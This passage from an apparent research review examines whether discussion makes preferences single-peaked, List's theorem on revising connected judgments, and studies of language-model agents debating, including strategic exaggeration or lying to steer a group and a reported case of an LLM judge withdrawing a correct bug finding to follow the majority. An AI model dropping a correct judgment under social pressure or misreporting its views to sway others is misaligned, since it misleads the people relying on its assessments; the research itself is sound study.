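Whether this defeats the third step depends on what "meta-agreement" means. If it means only agreeing on the relevant reasons, the step fails. If it also means agreeing that options get worse with distance from one's favourite, the step holds almost by definition, but the first step becomes even more demanding. The definition matters less than whether the middle option is a real compromise. A moderate room temperature usually is one, but half a railway line may not be, because a councillor could reasonably want the whole line, or failing that no line, and regard half a line as the worst use of the money.

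### Copying a ranking

Discussion could also produce single-peaked rankings without any of the three steps. List and colleagues describe a shallower route, cue-taking, in which people learn which ranking is typical of the politicians they identify with and adopt it. If the politicians' rankings fit one line, so will the public's, even if most of the public has never thought about what the line represents. Aldred raised the possibility that only cue-taking was happening, and worried that the dimension an analyst finds in a set of rankings might mean nothing to the voters.

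Copying can prevent cycles. If every voter copies one of two leaders with strict rankings, no cycle is possible whatever the leaders think, because the larger camp's ranking decides every contest. With three leaders, a cycle occurs only if the leaders' rankings form one and no camp has a majority.

When voters' rankings fit one line because they copied their leaders, that fit is no reason to regard the winner as a compromise. In the energy example, gas might win because one party's supporters all ranked it first, even though none of them weighed cost against cleanliness. And if the leaders' rankings stop fitting one line, their followers' rankings will too. Debating agents could easily copy one another in this way, because each agent's prompt contains the other agents' answers.

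List and colleagues try to tell the two routes apart by looking at how much people learn. If people work out a dimension from reasons, those who learn and think more should move closer to single-peakedness than those who learn little. The test is sensible but can't fully separate the two routes, because attentive participants may also be better at picking up which ranking goes with which camp.

### Relying on favourable circumstances

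Even if discussion often leads people to a shared dimension, a group that counts on this is relying on circumstances that its voting rule cannot guarantee. As we saw, List replies that builders take the same kind of risk with earthquakes.

This seems right as an answer to anyone who demands a rule that never fails, because by Arrow's theorem a group that refuses to risk cycles has to accept some other defect. It is weaker as reassurance about a particular group. Builders can consult long records of past earthquakes, but a new committee or panel of agents has no record of how its members tend to disagree. Earthquakes also happen regardless of how houses are built, whereas a politician who is about to lose on one dimension has a reason to raise a second, a tactic that Riker studied at length. Profiles that produce cycles may therefore turn up more often than chance would suggest.

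The evidence that cycles are rare supports majority voting but makes discussion look less necessary. If cycles are uncommon even where nobody has organised a deliberation, as List reports, deliberation can't be the only reason they are avoided. Part of the case for their rarity also depends on large numbers of voters, which a panel of three agents doesn't have.

If every member of a small panel submits a full ranking, a program can easily check for a cycle before anyone announces a result. If it finds one, the group can return to discussion or switch to a tie-breaking rule that it chose in advance.

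## What deliberative polls and simulations found

To test whether discussion gives people a shared dimension, researchers need full rankings from the same people before and after they talk. List and colleagues found such data in Deliberative Polls, which aim to show what the public would think about an issue if people knew more and had time to discuss it. The organisers interview a random sample, send balanced briefing materials to those who agree to attend, and bring them together for a weekend. Participants alternate between small moderated groups and sessions where they question experts and policymakers. The moderators try to stop anyone from dominating and don't steer the group towards or away from consensus. At the end, participants answer the original questions again.

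### Nine polls, thirteen issues

The data came from nine polls with between 132 and 343 participants each. In the six polls run for Texas electricity companies, participants ranked four ways of meeting demand for power. In three of those six, they also ranked broader goals such as low cost and environmental quality. The other three polls covered Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic, the future of the British monarchy, and two local questions in New Haven, Connecticut: how much service the airport should offer, and whether neighbouring towns should share property-tax revenue.

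On average, S (the largest share of people whose rankings fit one line) rose by 0.101, or about ten people in every hundred. The increase depended heavily on how much public attention the issue had already received, which List and colleagues judged for themselves:

| Prior attention | Issues | Average S before | Average change in S | Average change in S′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 0.486 | +0.141 | +0.212 |
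| Moderate | 3 | 0.308 | +0.116 | +0.149 |
| High | 3 | 0.751 | −0.006 | −0.014 |

The average rise across the ten issues of low or moderate salience was 0.134. The last column adjusts for the number of options, which matters because all three high-salience issues had only three options. List and colleagues had expected this pattern, since people have usually discussed a prominent issue long before the poll.

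S rose most on revenue sharing, from 0.52 to 0.80. The options there have a natural order, from full local control through voluntary agreements and state incentives to compulsory sharing. But S also rose on all nine Texas questions, where the order is less obvious.

### Structure without agreement

If everyone had simply come round to the same ranking, S would have risen too, because a unanimous group always fits one line. List and colleagues therefore measured agreement on first choices with a second index:

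A = p₁² + p₂² + … + p_k²

Here p₁ is the share of people who put option 1 first, and so on. A is roughly the chance that two randomly chosen people have the same first choice. It equals 1 if everyone has the same first choice and 1/k if first choices are split equally among the k options.

Across the thirteen issues, A fell by 0.046 on average and rose on only four. In the poll for the Texas company SWEPCO, for example, 103 of the 149 people with a clear first choice initially favoured new wind or solar plants. After deliberation, 65 of 224 did, while 115 favoured conservation. A fell from 0.52 to 0.37, while S rose from 0.41 to 0.56.

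This fall matters because the meta-agreement hypothesis predicts more structure without more agreement on the answer. If S and A had risen together, the simplest explanation would have been that people were converging. But the test is incomplete because A counts only first choices. Suppose half a group copies one leader's ranking of three options and half copies another's, and the leaders have different favourites. Then S is 1 and A is only 0.5, even though nobody has thought about what dimension the options lie on.

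List and colleagues also found that S tended to rise more where A fell more, and suggested that people were coming to agree on what their disagreement was about. But the correlation was only −0.31, which could easily be chance with thirteen issues.

### People without a first choice

A more serious problem is that S can rise because more people have a ranking, without existing rankings becoming any more structured. The study's definition of single-peakedness requires a first choice, so participants without one count against S even if they just hadn't formed an opinion. Of the 232 SWEPCO participants, 83 had no single first choice before the weekend, and only 8 lacked one afterwards.

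Among SWEPCO participants who had a first choice, the share fitting the best line fell from 94 of 149 (63%) to 129 of 224 (58%). The same correction on all thirteen issues cuts the average increase from 0.101 to about 0.05, and turns the increase into a fall on four of the six Texas policy questions. It also changes the correlation with A from −0.31 to about +0.45, so there is no reliable relationship in the data in either direction.

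Deliberation does help people form a ranking, but someone who is indifferent between all the options can't contribute to a cycle, so the corrected figures are probably a better guide to whether discussion protects majority voting from cycles. The revenue-sharing result still holds after the correction. The share fitting one line rose from 57% to 82%, while A barely changed (0.32 to 0.31).

Every issue had a Condorcet winner both before and after the weekend, so the polls can't show whether discussion can produce one where none existed. Nine of the thirteen results come from similar questions in one state, so they amount to fewer than thirteen independent tests. The standard errors are also uncertain, because researchers pick the best line after seeing the rankings, and nobody knows how S would then vary between random samples. List and colleagues estimated the errors as if they had fixed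 the line in advance, and on that basis the rise is statistically significant on nine issues.

### Changing lines and learning

On eight issues, the best-fitting line changed over the weekend. This complicates the measure, as the Australian poll shows. The options were a president elected by the people, a president appointed by parliament, and keeping the Queen. Before the weekend, the best-fitting line put direct election in the middle, and direct election won. Afterwards, the appointed president was in the middle and won. Neither change occurred among people from the original sample who stayed at home, or in a separate national sample of 3,439, so the weekend probably caused both.

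Yet S fell from 0.83 to 0.78. Some participants, mainly those who did worse on a factual quiz at the end, still had rankings that fitted the old dimension but not the new one. S fell from 0.86 to 0.68 among participants with lower quiz scores and rose from 0.79 to 0.88 among those with higher scores. A group's rankings can apparently look less structured while the group is switching from one dimension to another.

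List and colleagues could make the same comparison on ten issues. S rose by an average of 0.147 among participants who scored higher on the final quiz and by 0.052 among the rest, and it rose more in the better-informed group on every issue. They take this as a sign that people were not only copying politicians, but the evidence is indirect because participants were not randomly assigned to be better informed.

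### An experiment within the New Haven poll

*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, 2010) provides better causal evidence, from an experiment built into the New Haven poll. The researchers randomly assigned eight small groups (68 people) to discuss revenue sharing first and the airport second, and another eight (64 people) to do the reverse. Everyone filled in the questionnaire between the two discussions and again at the end. By the midpoint, both halves had received the same briefing materials and spent the same time at the event, but each had discussed only one of the issues there.

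On revenue sharing, S changed as follows:

| | First interview to midpoint | Midpoint to end |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed revenue sharing first | +0.21 | −0.02 |
| Discussed the airport first | +0.07 | +0.21 |

Each half made its large gain in the period when it discussed revenue sharing. The 0.07 is a rough estimate of the gain from reading the briefing and talking to family and friends.

Discussion raised S only slightly on the airport issue, from 0.77 to 0.81. Farrar and colleagues attribute this to the attention the issue had already received. In the year before the poll, the main local newspaper ran 74 articles on airport expansion and mentioned revenue sharing only seven times.

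This is good evidence that discussing an unfamiliar issue can make rankings more single-peaked, but it is a single result from sixteen discussion groups, and Farrar and colleagues make no formal claim of statistical significance. The design also cannot separate the effect of talk among participants from that of the sessions with experts, which are absent from the usual debate among language models. Requiring each group to agree on questions for the experts may also have encouraged a common view of the issue.

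### Simulated agents who exchange only rankings

Could preferences become coherent even if nobody gave a reason? Rafiee Rad and Roy studied this with computer simulations. Their agents have no concept of a dimension. Each starts with a random ranking of three options, and they take turns to announce their current rankings. After each announcement, every listener adopts the ranking r that minimises

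b × (distance from own ranking to r)² + (1 − b) × (distance from announced ranking to r)²

The number b is the listener's bias towards its own view. At 0.5, the listener gives the speaker's ranking as much weight as its own, and at 1 it never changes its ranking. Rafiee Rad and Roy considered only values of at least 0.5, because agents who gave any speaker more weight than themselves almost always reached complete consensus.

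With moderate bias, discussion removed cycles, but with strong bias it could create them. For example, suppose ties are not allowed, and the distance between two rankings is the number of pairs of options they order differently. Three agents with a bias of 0.8 start with the rankings xyz, zyx and yzx. These fit the line x-y-z perfectly, and y wins.

1. Agent 1 announces xyz.
2. Agent 2, who holds zyx, disagrees about all three pairs. Staying put would cost 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, while reversing one pair costs 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6. It therefore moves one step, choosing at random between yzx and zxy.
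3. Agent 3, who holds yzx, disagrees about two pairs. Staying costs 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 and moving one step costs 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, so it stays.

If agent 2 chooses zxy, the group's rankings form Condorcet's cycle. They also stop changing, because agents with this much bias change their ranking only when they hear its exact reverse, and no two agents now hold opposite rankings.

At a bias of 0.6, agents also move when they disagree about two pairs. They continue until no two of them disagree about more than one pair, which leaves at most two different rankings in the group. An odd number of agents with only two rankings can't form a cycle. Above about 0.83, no agent moves, so any initial cycle remains.

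The dangerous range in this version of the model is therefore narrow, from 0.75 to about 0.83. Sahrani (2025) replicated the model in *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation* and found nearly the same range. The replication simulated 100 groups of 51 agents, without ties, at each level of bias. No cycles remained below 0.73, but between 0.73 and 0.85 they appeared even in groups that had started without them.

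This happened only when distance was the number of pairs of options that two rankings order differently. Rafiee Rad and Roy also used two other measures, one that adds up how many places each option moves and one that counts steps between neighbouring rankings. In Sahrani's replication, groups using either of these still held all six possible rankings across the same range of bias. So the warning about strong bias depends partly on the choice of distance measure, which has little to do with how stubborn people are.

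The original simulations allowed ties, so the effect of discussion depends on which type of structure is measured. Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy report in *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation* that discussion brought groups closer to single-plateaued rankings under all three measures. Under two of them, it also took groups further from strictly single-peaked rankings, because agents caught between opposite preferences often settled on a tie. They also report that M. J. Abou Zeid repeated the original simulations with five and six options and found that discussion removed incoherent group preferences even more widely.

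These results make a rise in S weaker evidence of a shared dimension, because S can also rise when agents move towards one another's rankings. They also make the first-choice figures from the polls more informative. In the version without ties, agents with a bias of 0.6 end up with at most two different rankings between them, so A finishes at 0.5 or higher, compared with about a third in a large random group. On revenue sharing in New Haven, S jumped while A hardly moved, so something other than people moving towards one another's rankings must have raised S.

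### Speaking first and exaggerating

The simulations also showed that a group can become coherent for a bad reason. Rafiee Rad and colleagues varied the weight that listeners gave to each speaker, in groups of 3 to 99, and found that whoever spoke first had a large advantage. In large groups, the distance between the first speaker's original ranking and the group's final ranking averaged about a quarter of the maximum, compared with almost half for agents who neither spoke first nor carried the most weight. Only the first speaker announces their original opinion, because everyone else has moved towards that opinion before their own turn.

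Groups in which the first speaker had more influence also tended to end up closer to single-plateaued preferences, so some of the coherence came from the arbitrary speaking order. The first speaker's advantage was much smaller when agents gave their own views at least half the weight. On one measure, speaking first brought an agent 4.7 percentage points closer to the outcome in that case, down from 21.7.

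Agents can also gain by exaggerating. Suppose one agent wants abc and everyone else holds bac, with a bias of 0.6. If the first agent honestly announces abc, the others keep their ranking, because the two rankings differ on only one pair. If it announces acb instead, the others compromise on abc, the ranking it wanted. Sahrani gives a similar example and shows that the problem is general. A fixed discussion procedure followed by a vote is a more complicated voting rule, so the classic theorem about strategic voting applies to the two steps together. With three or more options, any rule that always picks one winner, and lets every option win under some profile, either gives one person all the power or sometimes rewards dishonesty. So single-peaked preferences may remove the incentive to lie in the final vote but leave it in the discussion.

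### Agents that learn where the options stand

Sahrani objected that Rafiee Rad and Roy's agents can't reach meta-agreement because they exchange only rankings. The thesis therefore adds a second model, based on one the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974. In DeGroot's model, each person repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of everyone's opinions, including their own. The weights each person assigns represent trust and add up to 1.

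Sahrani's agents average two things with one another: how strongly they support various policies, and where they think each candidate stands on those policies. They then rank the candidates by how closely the candidates' apparent positions match their own. Suppose two voters both oppose a policy. Voter 1 thinks candidate a doesn't support it at all (0) and candidate b supports it fully (1), and so prefers a. Voter 2 puts a at 0.9 and b at 0.1, and so prefers b. If voter 1 gives 70% of the weight to voter 2's estimates, voter 1's new estimates are 0.63 for a and 0.37 for b, and voter 1 switches to b. Voter 2, who gives voter 1's estimates only 20% of the weight, moves to 0.72 and 0.28 and still prefers b.

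Neither voter has changed their mind about the policy, so this captures the part of the meta-agreement hypothesis in which people agree on where the options lie. It doesn't explain how people discover a common dimension, because Sahrani fixes the list of policies in advance. Averaging also doesn't check whose estimates are right, so voter 1 would have switched even if voter 2's had been wrong.

To see whether real people change their opinions in this way, Sahrani used data from America in One Room, a deliberative event before the 2020 US presidential election. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2024) describes how more than 500 randomly selected registered voters discussed five national issues, while a control group only answered the surveys. The event might have allowed a larger test of single-peakedness, but its organisers didn't collect full rankings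 of the options.

Sahrani had complete answers from 247 of the 523 participants, and scored each person from liberal to conservative on 26 divisive questions. For individuals, the model's errors were larger at every stage than those from assuming that nobody would change their mind. It did better at predicting the averages of groups with similar starting views, but only for the first three or four rounds, after which its agents became too alike. It also predicted that liberals would move most, but conservatives did. Even the group-level success is weak evidence, because Sahrani tuned and tested the model on the same data.

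Sahrani then invented candidates, by copying one participant's opinions or averaging those of ten, and worked out how the agents would rank them. Cycles became rarer over time, and S rose quickly before levelling off. The model largely guarantees this result, because if every agent gives every other agent some weight, repeated averaging eventually leaves them with the same opinions and beliefs about the candidates, and therefore the same ranking. Sahrani concludes that the model is too simple to describe human deliberation, and calls for a study that records people's rankings as well as opinions before and after they talk.

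## How judgments on connected claims can change in discussion

Agents that debate a forecast or a diagnosis revise yes-or-no judgments, which are harder to revise than a ranking because changing one judgment may force a change in another. List asked which forms of discussion can handle these connections, and modelled each form as a judgment transformation function, which maps the members' judgments before discussion to their judgments after it. The model leaves out what people say to each other, so it covers patient argument, indoctrination and blind copying.

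### Unanimous and inconsistent

One simple pattern is for everyone to adopt the majority's view on each claim. This is what happens to the three agents in the climate example, where a is the claim about greenhouse gases and b the claim about Arctic ice:

| | a | If a then b | b | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 before | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent 2 before | yes | no | no | yes |
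| Agent 3 before | no | yes | no | yes |
| All three after | yes | yes | no | no |

The agents disagreed before the discussion, but each agent's judgments were consistent. By the end, they had all adopted the same inconsistent set of judgments. A second vote would be 3–0 on every claim, so an observer who measured only agreement would conclude that the discussion had gone very well.

If three agents each choose at random among the four consistent sets of judgments on these claims, deferring to the majority makes their judgments inconsistent in 6 of the 64 possible combinations, or about 9%.

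As with voting, a threshold above two-thirds prevents the contradiction but leaves some claims undecided. In a group of eight, suppose four agents start with agent 1's judgments, two with agent 2's and two with agent 3's. With a threshold of three-quarters, everyone comes to accept a and "if a then b", because six of the eight accepted each. Only four accepted b, so everyone ends up with no view on it, even though it follows directly from the two claims they accept.

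### Five conditions under which nobody changes their mind

List proved that the difficulty isn't specific to majorities. Write J_i for the set of claims that member i accepts before the discussion, K_i for the set that member i accepts afterwards, and R for the collection of all complete and consistent sets. The theorem uses five conditions:

- Universal domain: the function works for every profile (J_1, …, J_n) whose members' sets all belong to R.
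- Rational outputs: every K_i belongs to R.
- Consensus preservation: if J_1 = J_2 = … = J_n, then K_i = J_i for every i.
- Minimal relevance: for each member i, at least one pair of profiles that differ only in J_i leads to different sets K_i.
- Systematicity: whether K_i contains a claim p depends only on which members accepted p beforehand, and in the same way for every claim. Without the requirement to treat all claims in the same way, this becomes the weaker condition of independence.

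The only function that meets all five conditions is the one where K_i = J_i for every member and every profile, which means that no member ever changes their mind about any claim.

Most of the conditions are weak. Minimal relevance requires only that a person's starting view affect their final view at least once, in any direction. Consensus preservation applies only when people agree about every claim, so it allows two people who accept b for incompatible reasons to both abandon it once they discover the conflict.

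Systematicity is the demanding condition because it makes people consider each claim without regard to their views on the others. The best argument for requiring at least independence is that it helps protect a discussion from dishonesty. If people might care about any of the claims, honesty is always their best strategy if and only if the function satisfies independence and extra support for a claim never turns anyone against it.

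The proof treats the discussion as n separate aggregation problems. Each member i combines everyone's judgments, including their own, into one set, using an aggregation rule F_i that turns the starting profile into K_i. Together, the first three conditions and systematicity imply that every F_i is a dictatorship. The climate claims show why, if we read "if a then b" as false only when a is true and b is false. A group of people is decisive for member i if i ends up accepting any claim that exactly those people accepted.

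1. Of any group and its complement (everyone else), exactly one is decisive, because i must accept either a claim or its negation but not both. By consensus preservation, the whole membership is decisive.
2. Adding people to a decisive group leaves it decisive. Suppose the smaller group accepts b and the larger one accepts "if a then b". Member i accepts b, and therefore has to accept "if a then b", which follows from it.
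3. The overlap of two decisive groups is decisive. Let the first group accept a, let only the overlap accept b, and let everyone in the overlap or outside the first group accept "if a then b". That last set of people includes the whole second group, so by step 2 it is decisive. Member i therefore accepts a and "if a then b", and must accept b.
4. Now take the smallest decisive group. If it had two or more people, then by step 1 either one of them alone would be decisive, or everyone except that person would be. In the second case, the overlap with the original group would be decisive by step 3. Either way there would be a smaller decisive group, which is a contradiction. So the smallest decisive group is one person, and member i always copies that person.

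The last step of the proof uses minimal relevance, which rules out member i always copying somebody else, because i's own starting view would then never matter. Each member must therefore keep their own starting view.

For the climate claims, the theorem needs systematicity. Suppose that after discussion everyone accepts a only if all the members accepted it before, and accepts each of the other two claims if any member did. The result is always consistent, and the rule satisfies independence, so the members can change their minds without giving anyone a reason to lie. But it is a bad way to run a discussion. In the table, everyone would come to reject a and accept the other two claims, so agent 2 would reverse all three judgments. With rankings of three or more options, dropping systematicity does not avoid the theorem, because independence is enough.

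### What each escape costs

Since people do sometimes change their minds in discussion, at least one condition must fail. List considers giving up each in turn.

If universal domain is dropped and the members start with enough in common, they can safely defer to the majority. In the earlier five-person example, where the judgments were unidimensionally aligned, everyone would adopt the judgments of person 3, who stood in the middle and was consistent. But this assumes that the members' judgments already have the structure that discussion was supposed to create.

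Weakening the requirement of rational outputs lets people suspend judgment, as long as they are consistent and accept whatever follows from what they accept. Each member then has a fixed group of peers, including themselves, and keeps only the claims that everyone in the group accepted, so discussion can remove beliefs but not add them. If agents 1 and 2 are each other's peers, both still accept claim a but have no opinion on the rest.

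Giving up consensus preservation gains little, because the theorem still holds without it if the claims are slightly more closely connected. Giving up minimal relevance allows each member to copy a fixed opinion leader, and different members can follow different leaders. This might be sensible if the leader is an expert on all the claims, but the follower's own view then has no influence.

That leaves independence, which List considers the best condition to drop. Members can defer to the majority on the premises and work out the conclusion for themselves. More generally, they can take the claims in some order, adopting the majority's view on each unless their earlier answers already settle it. This always produces consistent judgments, but the result depends on the order:

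| Order | a | If a then b | b | Whose original view? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, if a then b, b | yes | yes | yes (inferred) | Agent 1 |
| b, a, if a then b | yes | no (inferred) | no | Agent 2 |
| b, if a then b, a | no (inferred) | yes | no | Agent 3 |

Whoever sets the order of the claims can lead the group to any of the three starting positions, much as an agenda setter can exploit a Condorcet cycle. Sometimes there is a good reason to take one claim first, perhaps because the evidence bears on it most directly.

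Language models can be sensitive to order too. In *Ask WhAI* (2025), which simulated medical consultations, how strongly a model playing a paediatrician believed a diagnosis depended partly on the order in which it met specialists.

### Denying a to block b

Considering claims together also gives people a reason to misreport their views. In List's example, an expert with agent 2's judgments wants colleagues to reject b. The group considers a first, then "if a then b", then b. If everyone is honest, a and "if a then b" each pass by two votes to one, and the colleagues infer b.

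Now suppose agent 2 pretends to reject a and, to stay consistent, also pretends to accept "if a then b". The group now rejects a by two to one and accepts "if a then b" unanimously. These two judgments don't settle b, so the colleagues follow the majority and reject b.

By lying, agent 2 gains its colleagues' agreement about b but loses the agreement about a that an honest discussion would have produced. In agent 2's view, the colleagues are wrong about the link in both cases. The lie is therefore worthwhile only if agent 2 cares more about b than about a, for example because a decision depends on b.

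List concludes that groups face a fairly fundamental trade-off between discussion that never changes anyone's mind and discussion that people can manipulate. The risk of manipulation may be worth accepting in a group whose members all want the right answer and have no stake in particular claims.

### Why consensus doesn't help

The theorem still applies under the older hope that discussion will end in unanimity. If the members must always finish with identical judgments, then F_1, …, F_n are all the same aggregation rule. Under universal domain, rational outputs, consensus preservation and systematicity, that rule is a dictatorship, so everyone adopts the view of the same fixed person. List notes the irony, since consensus was supposed to remove the problem of aggregation.

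A group that gives up systematicity can reach consensus without a fixed dictator, but the outcome may still be arbitrary. Slavkovik and Jamroga (2018), in *Iterative Judgment Aggregation*, designed a procedure in which agents announce their complete sets of judgments and then repeatedly move to a nearby consistent set if this reduces their total distance from the others. They considered three definitions of a single move, which give three different results for the climate table:

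- If a move changes one claim, nobody moves. Agent 2 can't change any single judgment and stay consistent. Agents 1 and 3 can, but each would get closer to one colleague and equally further from the other.
- If agents can jump to any consistent set, they copy one another at random until two of them match, and then the third joins them. They always end up agreeing on one of the three original sets, but chance determines which.
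- If agents can jump over inconsistent sets but not over a consistent compromise, agents 1 and 3 both move straight to agent 2's position.

Slavkovik and Jamroga prove that the copying version reaches consensus with probability 1 whenever the number of agents is odd. Every agent stays consistent throughout, but by copying, the group cannot reach a position that nobody held at the start.

### Constrained minimal revision

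List also proposes a class of functions that can leave people disagreeing in a structured way. They work in two steps:

1. The group uses the starting profile to decide which sets of judgments are reasonable to hold after the discussion. Ideally, majority voting is consistent for any combination of these sets.
2. Each member adopts the reasonable set closest to their original one. The distance could be the number of claims on which the two sets differ.

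For rankings, the first step can be to find the left-to-right order of the options on which the most people's rankings are single-peaked, and to allow only rankings that are single-peaked on that order. People who already have such a ranking keep it, and the others make the fewest pairwise changes needed to reach one, so the resulting profile is single-peaked.

The same procedure works for the climate claims. Suppose the group concludes that "if a then b" is true. Agents 1 and 3 can keep their judgments, but agent 2 has to either accept b or give up a, and both options are equally close to its original judgments. If agent 2 accepts b, the majority accepts all three claims. If agent 2 gives up a, the majority rejects a and b. Both results are consistent and neither requires unanimity, so this seems a good model of people who agree about how the claims are connected but disagree about the facts.

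These functions meet the first four conditions and violate independence. They guarantee a coherent vote, but not a sensible outcome. In Condorcet's cycle, three lines tie, each fitting two of the three voters. If y is in the middle, the third voter makes the swap described earlier and y wins. The same holds for x and z, so an arbitrary choice between lines would decide the election.

List suggests that the recipe may explain what happens in Deliberative Polls, but says that this needs testing. The version for rankings fits the poll results only loosely. It would raise every group's S to 1 and keep the line that fitted best at the start. In the polls, S rose much less and the best-fitting line often changed.

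### What happens when language models revise their answers

In the usual debate procedure, an agent rewrites its whole answer each round. It can consider several claims together, so independence need not hold, and the theorem doesn't rule out a change of mind. The other conditions may also fail. The new answer also depends on the arguments in the transcript and on random sampling, so two debates that start from the same judgments can end differently. Strictly speaking, the procedure therefore doesn't implement a judgment transformation function, and we can only ask which one the agents' behaviour resembles.

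Debate on opinion questions can resemble the function that leaves every judgment unchanged. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had groups of two or three recent models debate 50 political and social questions. An agent's final choice matched its first 92% to 97% of the time. Agents reported strong agreement in at least 71% of replies when told to be friendly and at most 19% when told to be hostile, but they rarely changed their answers. List's theorem doesn't explain this, because each question stood alone and the agents were free to revise their whole answer.

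Qian checked how one model, Qwen3.8-27B, responded to a colleague's objections. The model's most likely rating of its own earlier statement fell from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases, while it remained almost certain of its chosen option. The political theorist Gerry Mackie has suggested that persuasion among people often works like this, affecting connected beliefs before it affects the opinion under discussion. Ballots that record only the final answer would not show such changes.

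An agent that copies a colleague's entire answer behaves like a follower of an opinion leader if it always copies the same colleague, and like Slavkovik and Jamroga's copying agents if it copies the most popular answer. In both cases it stays consistent as long as the answer it copies is consistent. An agent that combines one colleague's premises with another's conclusion can become inconsistent even if both colleagues' answers are consistent.

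Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, came closest to making agents revise claim by claim. They used logic puzzles in which each character is a knight, who always tells the truth, a knave, who always lies, or a spy, who may do either. The agents first proposed roles for everyone, then debated one character at a time and were told to ignore the other characters' roles. This is close to revising each claim independently, but after each debate the agents revised their complete solutions, so they could repair any conflicts. The system finally took a separate majority vote on each character, so it could still combine parts of incompatible solutions.

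*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) describes a system closer to minimal revision. Each agent keeps a graph of its evidence, assumptions and claims, with a strength between 0 and 1 for each. The agent can add or update individual items but can't rewrite the whole graph. A program then lowers the strength of any claim that is now stronger than its weakest support. The system has no equivalent of the group's agreement on which positions are reasonable, so it doesn't guarantee a structured profile.

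It doesn't guarantee consistent agents either, because the program sets a maximum strength for each claim but no minimum. An agent could assign a strength of 0.9 to both *a* and "if *a* then *b*" but only 0.1 to *b*. If the strengths are probabilities, the strength of *b* should be at least 0.8.

### Consistency before and after debate

No published study seems to have measured whether debate makes language-model agents' judgments on connected claims more or less consistent when the agents could adopt any of several consistent positions. We therefore don't know how often debating agents end up unanimous but inconsistent, like the three in the climate table.

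The theorem assumes that everyone begins with consistent judgments, which may not hold for language models. *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion* (2025) cites work by Freedman and Toni showing that language models fail to express probabilistic beliefs in a logically consistent way. The problem may be shrinking, since *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that the most capable models give far fewer incompatible answers. It also found that models' beliefs change while they reason alone, so a fair test of debate would need a comparison group of agents that reconsider alone.

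Wang and Yang (2026), in *The Consistency Illusion*, measured whether agents that agree on the answer to a medical question also agree on the reasons. In one example, three agents all recommend atropine for a slow heartbeat but give three incompatible accounts of how it works. After one round of ordinary debate, the share of matched reasoning steps that contradicted each other fell from 10% to 4% on one set of questions and from 14% to 5% on another. Yet the agents' reasoning became slightly less similar, so debate may have reduced contradictions without leading the agents to a shared explanation.

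The fall in contradictions is uncertain because Wang and Yang left out the roughly 15% of questions on which no two agents agreed after debate. Under their worst-case assumption about those questions, contradictions rise instead. In any case, they compared different agents' reasoning and did not check whether each agent's own judgments were consistent with one another.

The logic puzzles come closer to testing whether debate makes judgments coherent. Each puzzle has a single solution, so a complete set of roles fits all the clues only if it is correct. In the puzzles with four characters, the share of agents with a fully correct solution rose from 35% to 77% during the debate, and the share of fully correct majority votes rose from 17% to 69%. Debate therefore made both the agents' solutions and the majority votes fit all the clues more often.

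The majority vote also did worse than the average agent, before and after the debate, at every puzzle size that Wu and colleagues report. Voting separately on each character may have mixed incompatible solutions, but a simpler possible explanation is that two weak agents often outvoted a strong one. These puzzles also can't reproduce the discursive dilemma, because if every agent's answers fit the clues, the agents must all agree.

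## Why language-model agents converge in debate

Debating agents can end up with the same answer for reasons other than persuasion and copying. An agent may change its answer because the prompt asks it to look again, and would have done so without any other agents. Each new round may also pull it further towards an answer it already favoured because of its training. To separate these causes, researchers hide the other agents' reasons, replace their answers with random ones, or ask agents to revise alone, and then measure how much agreement remains.

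### Seven judges and one round of debate

Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, asked seven models from seven companies whether 600 computer programs were correct. Other models had written the programs, and Shu established the right verdicts by running each program on a full set of tests. The judges were mostly cheap or mid-range models, such as Claude Haiku, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-4o-mini, which dates from 2024. They gave their first verdicts blind. In each of three later rounds, every judge saw the other six verdicts, without names and in random order, with up to 400 characters of reasoning for each. The judges gave usable verdicts in every round on 291 programs:

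| | Blind | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous votes | 39.5% | 95.2% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| Individual verdicts changed since the last round | – | 11.8% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Majority correct | 91.8% | 92.4% | 92.4% | 92.4% |

Nearly all the disagreement disappeared in the first round, while the majority corrected only two of its verdicts. Of the verdicts that changed in that round, 96.3% moved towards the majority the judge had just seen. One judge correctly found a bug, then withdrew the objection on the grounds that most reviewers thought the program was fine. This is premature convergence, in which a group settles on an answer before its members have properly examined the alternatives.

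Before the debate, the majority was wrong about 24 programs, and at least one judge dissented on 16 of them. After the debate, it was wrong about 22, and the judges were unanimous on all of them. But most of the dissent that disappeared was mistaken, since the majority had been right about 160 of the 176 programs on which the judges initially split. Debate therefore made the average judge more accurate but hardly changed the majority's verdicts. A split vote was only a weak sign of error on these programs, since the majority erred in 9% of split votes and 7% of unanimous ones. Dissent was more informative across all 600 programs, where 4–3 majorities were right 65.3% of the time and larger majorities 85.5%.

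Losing the dissent also made later checks less useful. Shu tried replacing one judge's vote at a time with the result of a quick, partial test of the program. Before the debate, this corrected the majority in 8 of 2,037 substitutions, and all 8 involved the same two programs. After the first round, no substitution changed the outcome, because a single vote can overturn only a 4–3 majority and almost no majorities that narrow were left.

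### How much of the agreement needed other agents

Shu then repeated the first debate round with parts of it missing. These results cover the 280 programs with usable verdicts in every version:

| What the judges saw before voting again | Unanimous votes | Share of the full debate's rise |
|---|---|---|
| (First vote, blind) | 43.2% | – |
| Random verdicts with stock justifications | 78.2% | 69% |
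| No other verdicts, only a request for a careful second look | 83.6% | 79.6% |
| The other judges' real verdicts, without reasons | 89.6% | 91.5% |
| Real verdicts and reasons | 93.9% | 100% |

Most of the agreement would have formed without any contact between the judges, probably because most of those who dissented before seeing the others' verdicts were wrong and many of them noticed on a second reading. Sharing reasons as well as verdicts raised unanimity by only 4.3 points.

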